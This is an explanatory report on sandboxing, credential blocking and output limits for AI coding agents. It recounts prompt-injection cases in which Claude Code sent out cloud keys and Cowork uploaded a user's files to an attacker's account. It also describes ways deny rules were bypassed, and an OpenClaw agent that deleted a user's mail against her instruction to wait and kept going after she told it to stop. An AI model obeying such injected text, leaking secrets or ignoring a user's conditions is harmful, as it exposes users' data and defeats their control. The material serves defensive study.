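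A virtual machine is the strongest of the four kinds of isolation. An attacker who exploits a flaw in its kernel gains control of the virtual machine, but would need a second flaw to reach the laptop. With bubblewrap, Landlock or Seatbelt, the agent's commands use the laptop's kernel, so one serious flaw there could give an attacker control of the laptop.

At first, Cowork's whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside it could grant an exception. But Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop that talks to the model outside and left only code execution inside, so Claude can now help the user fix the fault.

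The isolation created another problem for companies, because the security software that monitors programs on employees' laptops couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### What four coding agents allow by default

Codex and Cursor sandbox shell commands by default. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. The table shows what a sandboxed command can do in each agent under the default limits. The Codex entries are based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, and the Cursor entries are based on Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*.

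| Agent | Can read | Can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Nearly the whole disk | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Only domains the user has approved |
| Codex | Files almost anywhere | The project folder, except Git's data and agent settings, and temporary folders | Off |
| Cursor | The whole file system, except files the user has told it to ignore | The project folder, except some settings files, and temporary folders | Only domains the user has listed or approved |
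| Zed | Most of the file system | Open project folders, except Git's data, and a temporary folder | Only hosts the user has approved |

All four restrict writing to roughly the project folder but leave most of the disk readable. Anthropic warned in its June 2026 documentation that the default "still allows reading credential files such as ~/.aws/credentials and ~/.ssh/". In September 2026 the software company makandra was still telling its developers, in *Claude Code Sandbox*, that everything in the home directory was readable by default. Cursor's reference lists the SSH folder as always readable under the default setting.

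If the freelance developer runs her invoice job in one of these sandboxes, the agent's commands can't delete her tax records or alter another project. But they can still read her SSH and cloud keys and the .env file of every project on the laptop. At PocketOS, the agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file. A sandbox with these defaults would probably have let it read that file, and only the network limit could then have stopped it from using the token.

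Anthropic was more reassuring in its 2025 announcement, saying that a compromised Claude Code in the sandbox "can't steal your SSH keys". But the sandboxed agent can read those keys by default, so the claim depends entirely on the network limit.

### Why developers left reading open

A coding agent runs programs that its maker didn't write and can't list in advance, and these programs read files all over the disk. A test suite may load a language interpreter from one folder, shared libraries from another and the user's settings from a third. Write access is easier to restrict than read access because most of the files a build needs to change are in the project or a temporary folder.

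When Wiesen worked on Codex's sandbox for Windows, the operating system had no ready-made sandbox that suited a coding agent. AppContainer is for apps whose needs are known in advance. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, keeps the agent away from the user's real files and tools and isn't available in the Home edition.

Wiesen's first version ran commands under the user's own account but allowed them to write only in approved folders. To block network access, it changed settings that most programs follow but any program could ignore. To get a firewall that applied only to the agent's commands, he had to run them under separate Windows accounts.

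The separate accounts fixed the network limit but made many ordinary file reads fail, because Windows stops one user from reading another's profile folder. Codex was supposed to read whatever the user could, so the setup program now gives the new accounts read access to that user's profile and to the folders that hold Windows and its programs.

That in turn broke SSH, which doesn't accept private keys that other accounts can read. OpenAI's *don't grant sandbox read access to ~/.ssh and a few other dirs*, a change to the code for Codex's Windows sandbox, excludes the SSH folder and nine others from the new permissions, including the folders for Amazon and Azure credentials. The stated reason is the problem with SSH.

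On macOS and Linux, a user who wants a stricter limit can reverse the rule and have the sandbox block her home folder except for what the job needs. Anthropic's documentation gives a two-line example that blocks the home folder and allows the current project. In practice, the list of allowed folders grows. makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* reopens the folders of two version managers, which install Ruby and Node.js in the user's home folder. Without access to them, the agent could read a Ruby project but not run it.

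Anthropic's example has to go in the project's settings file, where the dot stands for the project. In the user's personal settings, the dot stands for Claude Code's own settings folder, so shell commands would be unable to read the project. The configuration from makandra goes in the personal file, so by Anthropic's account its dot doesn't restore access to the project.

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a Codex profile that blocks access to the entire disk, then restores access to the project and a set of folders that common tools need. OpenAI maintains that set, so users don't have to work out where their system keeps its compilers. Cursor has an optional "workspace" setting that makes the agent ask before it reads files elsewhere. The setting also limits what commands can read. In the SSH folder, they can read only the list of servers the user has connected to before, so a command that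 logs in with a key from that folder will fail.

Claude Code has since added a single setting that blocks commands from reading home folders and attached drives outside the working folders. For an invoice job, a strict read limit takes little work to set up, since the agent needs only a few common programs and one folder. A developer who works on six projects with different tools will need longer, and will be left with the default read access if they give up halfway.

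### Windows 11's consent for personal folders

In the agent features Microsoft was testing in Windows 11, the agent ran under its own Windows account, so it didn't start with the user's access. If it needed the user's files, Windows asked the user to share six personal folders: Desktop, Documents, Downloads, Music, Pictures and Videos. As Microsoft described the preview in late 2025, the user decided separately for each agent but had to grant all six folders or none.

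This protects keys better than the coding agents' defaults do, because Windows normally keeps the SSH folder outside those six folders. It protects private documents much less well. If the developer keeps her invoices in Documents, an agent that needs to read them also gets access to her downloaded bank statements and family photographs, whereas Cowork would let her share only the invoice folder.

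### The exercise of February 2026

An internal exercise at Anthropic shows why read access matters. A prompt emailed to a colleague led Claude Code to send out Amazon cloud keys in 24 of 25 retries.

If the runs were independent, 24 successes out of 25 would fit a true success rate from about 80% to nearly 100%. But this is the rate for one prompt, written by someone who knew the product well. Anthropic doesn't name the model or say how many employees the researcher approached. We therefore can't estimate from this result how often such an attack would work on the public, and there was no comparison with sandboxed runs.

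In the exercise, the model's training offered almost no protection against this prompt. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

Anthropic says that a file limit blocking access to the key folder and a network limit blocking the outgoing request would have worked. Under the defaults in the June documentation, the sandbox would have let a command read the keys. The proxy would then have stopped the request until the employee decided whether to approve an unfamiliar domain. The employee, who had just pasted in the prompt as a favour to a colleague, might well have approved it. Blocking the folder protects the keys without relying on that decision. It also keeps them out of the conversation, and so away from the model's provider.

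The prompt nearly caused a second incident when the team posted it in the company's Slack for discussion. Somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack, so the team added a distinctive string to the thread that would help it notice if an agent picked up the instructions.

### Data that left through an approved domain

A network limit can also fail while working as designed. Cowork's virtual machine could send data only to approved domains, including that of Anthropic's own programming interface (API), which the product needs to work. An outside researcher reported a case to Anthropic in which a malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a code that identifies the account making a request.

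Claude followed the instructions. It read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage using the attacker's key, which put them in the attacker's account. The proxy checked the request's destination and let it through because the domain was approved.

The proxy had checked the destination but not the account. Anthropic now regards approving a domain as allowing everything a program can do there, which in this case included uploading files to any customer's account. It fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine. This proxy reads traffic to Anthropic's API, passes on only requests that carry that session's token, and blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

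Anthropic couldn't make this check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer. Only the virtual machine can identify which token belongs to the session.

The repair covers one domain, and other popular domains have the same problem. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that approving a broad domain such as github.com can let data out, since anyone can open an account there and receive uploads. Claude Code's built-in proxy can't make a check like Cowork's because it doesn't decrypt traffic. It relies on the domain name the program gives when it connects, so a program may be able to name an approved site and reach a different one. A company can substitute a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but it then has to maintain that proxy and install its certificate in the sandbox.

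Cowork's limit on file access still worked. The attacker could get files from the shared folder but not the user's SSH keys or mail, because the virtual machine had no access to them. If the same network flaw had existed in a sandbox that could read the whole disk, the attacker could have taken far more.

File limits and network limits therefore protect each other. If the network limit fails, the file limit determines which files an attacker can steal. Without a file limit, a sandboxed command can also get around the network limit. Many programs run a start-up file from the user's home folder, and if the command can edit that file, its changes will run later outside the sandbox with full network access. Anthropic warns of a similar risk with a Claude Code setting that turns off file limits but keeps network limits, because a command could then rewrite the agent's own settings.

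Programs on the same computer can communicate through local sockets, which can let a sandboxed command bypass both limits. Docker, which runs software in containers, accepts instructions through such a socket and has wide powers over the computer, so a sandboxed command that can use Docker's socket effectively controls the whole computer.

### Tools outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow a separate set of permission rules, which Claude Code checks itself. If the developer adds her SSH folder to the sandbox's list of blocked folders, shell commands can no longer read her keys, but that entry doesn't stop the built-in Read tool from reading them.

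She can block both with a permission rule that denies reading the folder, because Claude Code applies such rules to the Read tool and adds them to the sandbox's list. A University of Vermont guide recommends this kind of rule for folders that Claude should never touch. Users can't override the rule when an administrator sets it, but they can reopen a folder that only the sandbox's list blocks.

As in Cowork, local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, and so do hooks. Codex's sandbox also doesn't cover MCP servers or app connections, which rely on their own controls.

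Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code, all of which let it process input from a project folder before asking the user whether she trusted the folder. In the most direct case, a code repository contained a settings file that defined a hook. Claude Code read that file at startup, so a stranger's hook could run on the user's machine. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it processes the project's settings.

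An agent can also affect programs outside the sandbox through the files it is allowed to change. If a developer lets it edit her project and later runs the project's build script in an ordinary terminal, any code the agent changed in that script runs with her full rights. Sandboxes protect certain folders, shown in the table, because Git and code editors run scripts and apply settings they find in a project. These protections can't cover every such file, because editing build scripts is part of the agent's job. Zed advises users to review changes before committing them and to turn off editor features that run a project's code automatically.

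Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine if the user wants one boundary around its tools and the MCP servers and hooks it starts. The agent can still access any credentials the user passes into the container or virtual machine, and the environment variables that commands inherit.

### Exceptions and silent failures

Some programs don't work in a sandbox. Docker is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and GitHub's command-line tool may fail to verify secure connections under Seatbelt. The user can exempt such programs, which then run with her full access. If an exempt program takes its instructions from a file in the project, the agent can edit that file and use the program to act with the same access.

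Claude Code can also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. The user normally sees a prompt, but if she has written a rule to stop prompts for a download command, that rule also approves running it outside the sandbox, which she may not realise. In the mode that skips all permission prompts, Claude Code reruns the command without asking.

She can turn off these retries with a setting called strict sandbox mode. Until version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn them back on, so a repository she had downloaded could weaken a limit she had chosen. Her setting now takes priority.

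At first, Cursor's agents kept repeating blocked commands without change. Haugland says the company then began including the reason for the failure in the result, sometimes with a recommendation to request more access. The agents recovered much better after that. However, the change also means that a blocked command can lead to another approval prompt, and the sandbox was meant to reduce those prompts.

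A sandbox may also fail to start. Bubblewrap needs a kernel feature that lets ordinary users create namespaces. Ubuntu has restricted this feature since version 23.10 because attackers had misused it, so a new Ubuntu laptop may need extra configuration before the sandbox works. If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, it runs commands without one by default. On native Windows, it always runs them unsandboxed. Zed may also run the command unsandboxed on Linux, with a warning in the command's output that an inattentive user could miss.

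Codex is stricter. OpenAI says that on a Mac it refuses to run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen limits, and that on Linux and Windows it rejects limits it can't enforce. Claude Code has an optional setting that makes it exit instead of continuing without a sandbox. Anthropic suggests this setting for companies that require a sandbox, but individual users have as much reason to turn it on, since they may have switched off prompts because they believed the sandbox was working.

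A user can test whether Claude's commands run in the sandbox by asking Claude to create a file in her home folder, outside the project. If the file appears and she hasn't allowed writing there, the command ran without the sandbox. Claude has to run the command, because commands she types into Claude Code herself usually run outside the sandbox.

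## Blocking credential files by name and type, early 2026

By default, a sandbox lets commands read most of the disk, so a user who wants to protect her keys has to specify which files are off limits. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in list of credential files.

Users often add patterns instead of full paths. An asterisk in a pattern stands for any text, so *.pem matches every file ending in .pem, a common format for private keys and certificates. Other typical entries are .env, id_rsa (the traditional name for an SSH private key) and .aws/, the folder that holds Amazon cloud keys. These entries form a block list, which blocks matching files and permits all others.

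### What enforces the rule

A user can forbid .env in four different places, and the protection she gets depends on which program acts on the entry.

The weakest place to put a block is the agent's standing instructions, which Claude Code reads from a file called CLAUDE.md. An instruction such as "never open .env" becomes part of the prompt, and no program checks whether the model follows it. In *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026), a developer whose team had already tried this was still looking for something stronger. The instruction is easy to add and may prevent some accidents, but hostile text in an email could cause the model to ignore it.

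An ignore file is a list of patterns in the project's top folder. It uses the same format as .gitignore, which lists the files that Git should leave out of a repository. An ignore file works only if the agent's maker has written code to apply it. Cursor has done this for .cursorignore, and its sandbox blocks files that match the patterns in that file.

A deny rule goes in the agent's settings. Before running a tool call, the agent's program compares it with the rule and refuses the call if they match. This check is ordinary code, so the model can't get past it by giving reasons for the call. But the program can check only what the call contains, and a shell command may not name the files it will open.

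A kernel rule makes the operating system refuse to open the file for any process in the sandbox, whatever command started it. It is the only one of the four methods that reliably stops a script from opening the file, but it is also the most likely to break a program that needs the file.

### The Register's test of an ignore file

The Register's *Claude Code ignores ignore rules meant to block secrets* (2026) describes a January 2026 test in which journalists created a folder with a .env file of sample secrets and a .claudeignore file that listed .env and .env.*. They started Claude Code 2.1.12 and asked it to read the .env file, which it did. Adding .env to .gitignore made no difference. Claude printed the secrets, along with a warning not to commit the file. Claude Code's setting to respect .gitignore is on by default, but it applies to the menu for picking files.

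When the journalists had asked Claude how to keep it from reading .env, it answered that Claude Code would not read anything listed in .claudeignore.

.claudeignore was probably never a feature, though the article treats it as one that doesn't work. In its September 2025 documentation, Anthropic told users to block files with deny rules, which had replaced an older setting called ignorePatterns. The company states in its current documentation that a .claudeignore file "has no effect". The model may have generalized from the ignore files of other tools.

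A user who follows this advice gets no error message, so she has no reason to suspect that her file is unprotected. When The Register instead put a deny rule in the project's settings, Claude Code refused to read the file. Testing any rule of this kind with invented secrets is a sensible precaution and takes a minute.

### Deny, ask and allow

In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks a tool call, an ask rule triggers a prompt to the user, and an allow rule lets the call through without one. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks these permission rules in that order and acts on the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If a user denies every command of Amazon's cloud tool but allows the one that lists stored files, Claude Code still blocks the listing command.

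The order also applies across settings files. A deny rule in a project's shared settings overrides an allow rule in the user's own, so a team can commit its deny rules to the repository and they will apply to everyone who works on the project. Mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code, are an exception. On a computer with neither company-managed settings nor a business login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block.

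A rule to block .env is written Read(./.env). It stops the Read tool from opening the file for the model and the ordinary editing and writing tools from changing it. The tool for editing notebooks (documents that mix text with code) needs its own rule. Claude Code makes what Anthropic calls a "best-effort attempt" to apply the rule to its search tools, to files the user mentions in a prompt and to text they have selected in a connected editor. The rule also covers shell commands that name the file and use a program Claude Code recognises as reading files, such as cat or head.

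In September 2025, Anthropic promised that files matching a deny rule would be "completely invisible to Claude Code". It now describes the effect of deny rules more modestly and more accurately.

Users can also easily write a rule that blocks the wrong file. In most programs, a path that begins with a slash starts from the root of the disk, but in a Read rule it starts from a folder that depends on which settings file contains the rule. A full path must begin with two slashes. A user who writes Read(/secrets/**) in her personal settings blocks a folder inside Claude Code's own settings folder and leaves the secrets folder in her project open. Claude Code also accepts a deny rule such as Grep(docs/**), named after one of its search tools, but doesn't apply it to searches of that folder.

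### Searches and scripts

A correctly written rule can still fail to stop a shell command from reading a file. In *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets*, jankovd describes a project whose settings blocked reading the folder that held its secrets file. Lines from that file still appeared in what looks like the output of a text search. The rules applied when Claude Code used its Read tool, but the search had reached the file another way.

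Claude Code can check a command only by its text. A rule that blocks .env matches a command that prints the file, because the file's name is in the text. The rule misses a command that searches every file in the project for the word "token", because the name doesn't appear even though the search will open .env. It also misses a command that contains only the name of a test script, when the line that loads .env is in a library the script uses. To enforce the rule, Claude Code would have to predict every file that an arbitrary program will open, which it can't do from the command's text.

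The sandbox closes this gap because it also applies the user's Read deny rules, and the kernel enforces them when a program tries to open the file, not when the model writes the command. By October 2025, Anthropic was telling users that sandboxed commands could not read files denied in their permission settings. With the sandbox on, jankovd's search should have returned an error for the secrets file instead of its contents. If the user exempts a command from the sandbox, Claude Code again relies on checking the command's text.

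Some sandboxes can block specific files but not every file whose name matches a pattern, so they have to search for matching files and block the ones they find. According to *ai-jail 1.16.2*, the documentation for an independent tool that runs coding agents in a sandbox, the tool's patterns match only files that exist when it builds its policy. If a set-up script creates a .env.local file later, a matching pattern won't protect it.

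Codex can also block files by pattern. *Codex CLI Filesystem Security* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an access level called "none", new in version 0.125, which denies reading. Its example configuration applies this level to .env files in the project and to the folders that hold SSH, Amazon and GitHub credentials. On some systems, Codex has to find the matching files before the sandbox starts. The example limits that search to a depth of three folders, so a .env file further down could remain readable.

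### Symbolic links and long commands

Deny rules have also failed when the tool call did name a file. According to GCVE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026), versions of Claude Code before 2.1.7 did not strictly enforce deny rules for files reached through a symbolic link, so Claude Code could read a denied file if it had access to a link to that file. The record, CVE-2026-25724, appeared on 6 February 2026. GitLab notes that users with automatic updates received the fix.

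Claude Code now checks both the path in the request and the file it leads to. An allow rule applies only if both match, but a deny rule applies if either does. Suppose a user has allowed access to her project folder and denied access to her SSH folder, and the project contains a link to an SSH key. The key is in the SSH folder, outside the project, so the deny rule applies and the allow rule doesn't.

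GCVE lists two severity scores for the flaw. The GitHub advisory gives it 2.3 out of 10, assuming that an attack needs particular conditions and some user involvement, and would expose little confidential data. The National Vulnerability Database gives it 7.5, assuming that an attack needs neither and would expose a lot. The advisory's assumptions about the attack are more realistic, since someone has to put a suitable link where the agent will follow it. But its low estimate of the exposure is odd, because users write deny rules for the files they consider sensitive.

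Until version 2.1.268, Claude Code did not apply a deny rule for a folder that is itself a symbolic link, such as /etc on a Mac, when a request gave the folder's real location. A separate flaw in how Claude Code checked very long commands came to light in April 2026. In manual mode, it now asks for approval of any command longer than 10,000 characters.

### One password in eight places

Even if every check works, a pattern describes only a file's name, and a file with any name can contain a password. Suppose the freelance developer keeps a web project's database password in .env. Over a year of work, copies of the password have ended up elsewhere.

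Two published lists give an idea of what users typically block. Anthropic's sample settings cover `.env`, `.env.*` and everything in a folder called `secrets`. *How to manage permissions and sandboxing*, a guide from the consultancy Inventive HQ, covers `.env`, `.env.*`, `credentials.json`, `*.pem` and `*.key`.

| Where the password is | How it got there | Does either list match? |
|---|---|---|
| .env | The developer stored it there | Yes |
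| .env.production | She made a second settings file for the live site | Yes |
| docker-compose.yml | This file starts a local copy of the database with the same password | No |
| logs/app.log | A failed connection left the full database address in an error message | No |
| ~/.bash_history, the shell's record of past commands | She once typed the password as part of a command | No |
| Git history | She committed .env by mistake and deleted it the next day | No |
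| tests/fixtures/accounts.json | She copied real settings into the test data | No |
| .claude/settings.local.json | She approved a command containing the password, and Claude Code saved the command | No |

Each list catches two of the eight copies. Inventive HQ's three extra patterns catch no additional copies because they are meant for keys and other kinds of credential file. Two in eight is not an estimate for projects in general, since a tidy project may have no stray copies.

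The case in the last row has happened to real developers. bdtechtalks reports in *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* that the security company Lakera monitored about 46,500 npm packages and found that 428 contained this settings file, where users keep their deny rules. Of those files, 33, in 30 packages, included live credentials. According to IT Brief UK, these included npm and GitHub tokens, and email addresses with passwords embedded in commands.

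The developer could add the missing files to her list. Blocking the shell history and the settings file would cause few problems, because an agent seldom has a reason to read either. But an agent needs the other four for some tasks. It can't repair the local database without reading the compose file, or find out why the site crashed without the log. The tests fail if the sandbox blocks the test data, and the agent can't use Git without access to Git's data.

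She would do better to remove the copies. The compose file can take the password from .env, and the tests can use a made-up one. Git's history will still contain the password, so she also has to change it on the database. That makes the old copies in the log and the shell history useless as well.

### Harmless matches and jobs that need the secret

Patterns also match files that contain no secret. Many projects include .env.example, a template with placeholder values that shows new developers which settings they need. The pattern .env.* blocks this file, so an agent setting up the project can't read it. In Claude Code, the user can add an exception, Read(!.env.example), after the deny rule. The exception works only on rules from the same settings file, so if an administrator has blocked .env.* for the whole company, developers can't unblock the template.

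Other patterns are just as imprecise. The pattern *.key is meant for private keys but also matches Apple Keynote presentations, and *.pem also matches public certificates. An entry for id_rsa misses newer SSH keys, usually named id_ed25519. Blocking the whole .ssh folder catches both, and is generally the better choice when credentials have their own folder.

Some jobs need the secret that a block would hide. The developer in *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* considered setting file permissions so that Claude could not open .env, but feared that this would also keep the application from running in test mode. Running Claude under a separate account seemed too restrictive. A kernel rule causes the same problem, because tests that the agent runs in the sandbox can't read the password they need to log in to the database. With a deny rule and no sandbox, the tests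 run, but any script the agent writes can also read the password.

The ai-jail tool can replace .env with an empty file instead of blocking access to it. A program that only checks that the file exists will then start, but one that needs a password from it will fail later, perhaps with a more confusing error. For tests, the simplest solution is a separate database of invented data. The agent can be allowed to read a file containing that database's password, since a thief would gain nothing from it. Jobs that need the real password need the methods in "Keeping credentials out of the agent's environment, 2026".

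### Scanning returned text for secrets

A scanner reads a file's contents, so it can catch a password in a log or a compose file. It checks the text a tool returns before the agent's program adds it to the prompt, and replaces anything that looks like a secret with a placeholder. When The Register ran its test, a user had just filed a complaint that Claude Code did not redact secrets this way, and complaints from November 2025 were still open.

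Scanners are best at detecting credentials with a fixed format. Many GitHub tokens begin with "ghp_", and a private key in a .pem file starts with a line that identifies it as a private key. Ordinary text rarely contains either, so a scanner can remove them with few false alarms. The identifier in an Amazon long-term key usually begins with "AKIA", but the 40-character secret has no prefix.

A password that a person made up, such as "harbour-lamp-42", has no fixed format, so the scanner has to rely on the surrounding text, for example the word "password" before an equals sign. That would probably work for .env and the compose file, but not for test data that lists bare values. Some scanners also flag strings that look random, which produces false alarms on the long identifiers that Git gives to every saved change. If the scanner removes those identifiers, the agent can't refer to a particular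 version of the code.

bdtechtalks quotes a Lakera researcher on why existing scanners often miss the credentials in Claude Code's settings files. These scanners are very good at finding known patterns in source code and its history, but here the credentials are inside approved shell commands in a file that the tools weren't built to check. This is partly a matter of where the scanners look. A GitHub token has the same prefix in a settings file as anywhere else, so a scanner that checks everything a tool returns could still recognise it. The passwords embedded in commands would remain difficult.

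If the developer gives the scanner the actual password, it can search for that exact text without having to recognise a format. GitHub's automated workflows do this to keep registered secrets out of their logs. In the sample project, this method would catch the password in all eight places if the tool's output contained it unchanged. It would miss the password if a program had encoded some of its characters, as often happens in web addresses. With a very common database password such as "postgres", the scanner would also remove every mention of the Postgres database program. The scanner needs its own copy of each secret, which the user has to keep where the agent can't read it.

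A list of common credential file names might not have covered the file where the PocketOS agent found its token. A scanner that recognised the token would have replaced it with a placeholder, which the hosting service would have rejected. But a scanner checks only the output returned to the model, so it would miss a token that the agent used through a script without printing it.

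## Limiting how much content a tool returns, 2025 to 2026

A size cap is simpler than a scanner, which has to recognise a secret before it can remove it. To apply a cap, a tool only has to count. The tool might return at most 10 KB of a file, 200 lines per read, 25,000 tokens per result or 20 messages per search. A token is the unit in which a model reads text and averages about four characters in ordinary English.

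Caps on tool output mainly keep large results from filling the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. They also save money, since providers usually charge by the token, and slow down an agent that is copying data in bulk. But a result under the cap can still contain a password.

### What happens at the limit

When a result is too large, a tool can return an error, truncate the result, or split it into pages that the agent requests one at a time.

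According to Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP*, Claude Code warns the user when a result from an MCP tool exceeds 10,000 tokens and has a default maximum of 25,000, which the user can change with an environment variable. Xpoz runs an MCP server that supplies social media posts. Its help page *How to increase the default token limit in Claude Code* quotes the error message Claude Code returned when a result of 25,013 tokens exceeded the maximum, with instructions to use paging or filtering. The server returns 100 objects per page by default, but Xpoz still advises users to raise Claude Code's limit, and its *Claude Code doesn't return results* suggests 100,000 tokens.

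The maker of an MCP server can also raise the limit for text from a particular tool to as much as 500,000 characters, whatever maximum the user has set. Claude Code Digest (2026) dates this option to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026. It suits tools that return large but necessary content, such as the full structure of a database. The limit would make little sense as a security control, because the maker of a malicious server could raise it.

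Anthropic now says that Claude Code saves text results above its default threshold to disk and gives the model a reference to the file. This keeps the conversation short, but the model can still read the whole file in pieces, and saving the file leaves another copy of the data on the user's disk.

Other tools let the caller choose the cap, so an agent that runs the commands sets its own limits. The documentation for gogcli (2026), a command-line tool for Gmail and other Google services, has examples that limit a mail search to 10 results and the text of a document to 10,000 bytes.

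### One key and a whole mailbox

An SSH private key of a common modern type is about 400 bytes. Even if every character counted as a token, the key would use less than 2% of Claude Code's default limit on tool output. A limit low enough to block the key would also cut off most emails after a few sentences.

Caps do more to slow the copying of a whole mailbox. Suppose the freelance developer has 50 MB of mail. If her mail tool returns at most 10 KB per call, an agent would need 5,000 calls to read everything. It would need about 500 calls with a cap of 25,000 tokens, which is roughly 100 KB of English text, and about 100 calls with the 500,000 characters that a server's maker can allow.

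A rate limit restricts how many calls the agent can make in a given time, and a session budget restricts how much data those calls can return in total. The table compares a rate limit of ten calls a minute with a session budget of 200 KB.

| Limit | Reading one 400-byte key | Reading the 50 MB mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| 10 KB per call | One call | 5,000 calls |
| 10 KB per call and ten calls a minute | One call | 8 hours and 20 minutes |
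| 200 KB per session | Uses 0.2% of the budget | Stops after 0.4% of the mail |

A per-call cap limits the damage from a single mistake, such as opening a database backup instead of a settings file. A rate limit gives the user time to notice a bulk copy and stop it, so it helps little on an unattended machine. Only the session budget limits the total loss, and it resets with each new session. None of the three protects small secrets such as SSH keys, since 500 of them fit within the 200 KB budget.

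The 0.4% could also be the most valuable part of the mailbox. An agent acting on hostile instructions can search for "password" first, and the 200 KB budget holds about forty messages of 5 KB each. The developer can't make the budget much smaller, because her invoice job needs 36 messages, three from each of a dozen clients.

A session budget works only if every call goes through the program that does the counting. If the mail and file tools have separate budgets of 200 KB, the agent can read 400 KB in total, and a shell command that fetches mail directly may not count towards either budget. Surapani and colleagues call limits on such accumulation "aggregation bounds" and name them as one of the two main unresolved gaps in controlling what agents may do.

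### The cost of reading part of a document

A model that receives only part of a document may act as if it had read all of it. If a tool returns the first 10 KB of a client's contract, the agent may draft a reminder after 30 days even though a clause near the end allows 60. A tool that cuts off a result should mark the cut and give the full length so that the model can request the rest. Refusing to return an oversized result also avoids this mistake but requires another call.

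If a scanner checks only the first 100 KB of each result to save time, and a tool returns a 400 KB log, a password in the last 300 KB will reach the model. A scanner that recognises a private key by its opening line may also miss the key if the result is split into pages and one page ends just after that line, because the next page contains the key without the line that identifies it. Scanning the complete result before dividing it is safer. If the agent's program saves a large result to disk, the scanner also has to check what the model later reads from that file.

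### When the conversation is too long

Paging limits the size of each result, but the pages still add up in the conversation. When the conversation approaches the model's limit, many agents replace its older part with a summary, in a step called compaction. OpenClaw does this automatically by default and keeps the most recent messages unchanged. Before compacting, it can also run a hidden step in which the model saves notes to disk. In Inspect, a framework for testing models, compaction starts by default when the conversation fills 90% of the context window, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.

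A summary of a long job usually records the goal and the progress, but it may leave out a condition the user set at the start, such as waiting for her approval.

### The inbox deletion of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that the AI agent OpenClaw had been deleting her mail after she told it to confirm before acting. She had asked it to check her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

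In the screenshot, the agent runs searches limited to 20 messages each, and commands to trash everything in the inbox older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. One command includes a comment to keep looping until everything old is gone. Within about three minutes, Yue asked what the agent was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. The cap of 20 messages per search didn't protect her, because the agent could search again.

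Yue's posts and screenshot are first-hand evidence of what she asked for and which commands the agent ran, but her explanation of the cause is an inference. She wrote that the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real one was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. The screenshot as described shows the agent's commands but not the compaction summary, so it can't confirm this. Leftover "be proactive" instructions in the agent's files may also have been a cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which Yue says she had deleted all the ones she could find, but may have missed some.

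The extent of the loss is also uncertain. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Fortune (2026) quotes a speaker at a technology conference who said it deleted Yue's "entire inbox", but the command shown in the screenshot excluded recent mail and the messages on the keep list. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails.

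PC Gamer says the incident may never have happened. It also quotes a reply to Yue claiming that a message containing only "stop" would have ended the agent's task. She had used the word only in longer messages. If the reply is right, the emergency stop depended on exact wording, which is a poor design for someone in a panic.

### Tests of the compaction explanation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, modelled an experiment on Yue's account. They gave an agent based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The agent could read up to 25 emails per call. The whole inbox came to about 157,000 tokens, so a call returning 25 emails averaged around 8,500, less than the size at which Claude Code warns its users. About twelve such calls would pass the 100,000 tokens at which the experimenters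 triggered compaction.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, a scripted user told it to continue but approved no deletions, and it deleted mail in 30 of the 100. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the instruction to wait was still in the summary, and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The experimenters produced only 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, so the sessions were not fully independent and the percentages are less certain than they would be from 100 separate runs.

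In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found the same pattern with seven models and nine tasks, such as sending an email when a rule forbade outside recipients. No model broke a rule that was still in the conversation. After compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% to 59% by model. In 81 runs that three other models reviewed, the agents never broke a rule that had survived in the summary, but broke 40% of those that had not.

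Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, which probably made the problem worse. When he cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules retained fell from 88% to 23%.

Together, the two experiments make Yue's explanation of what happened in her inbox plausible, though neither can confirm it. They also suggest that a standing rule belongs in the system message, which holds instructions that an agent's program keeps outside the summary. In a smaller test with three models, Chen found that compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, but violations rose by 50 percentage points when the user gave the same rule during the conversation.

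Wang and colleagues tried a different remedy, in which a small second model picks out the user's standing conditions as she writes them. The agent's program stores these separately and adds them after each summary. This preserved more than 90% of the conditions in three kinds of long conversation, compared with an average of 17% for the ordinary compaction methods they tested. One of those methods, which kept only the last five turns, preserved almost none of the conditions set at the start.

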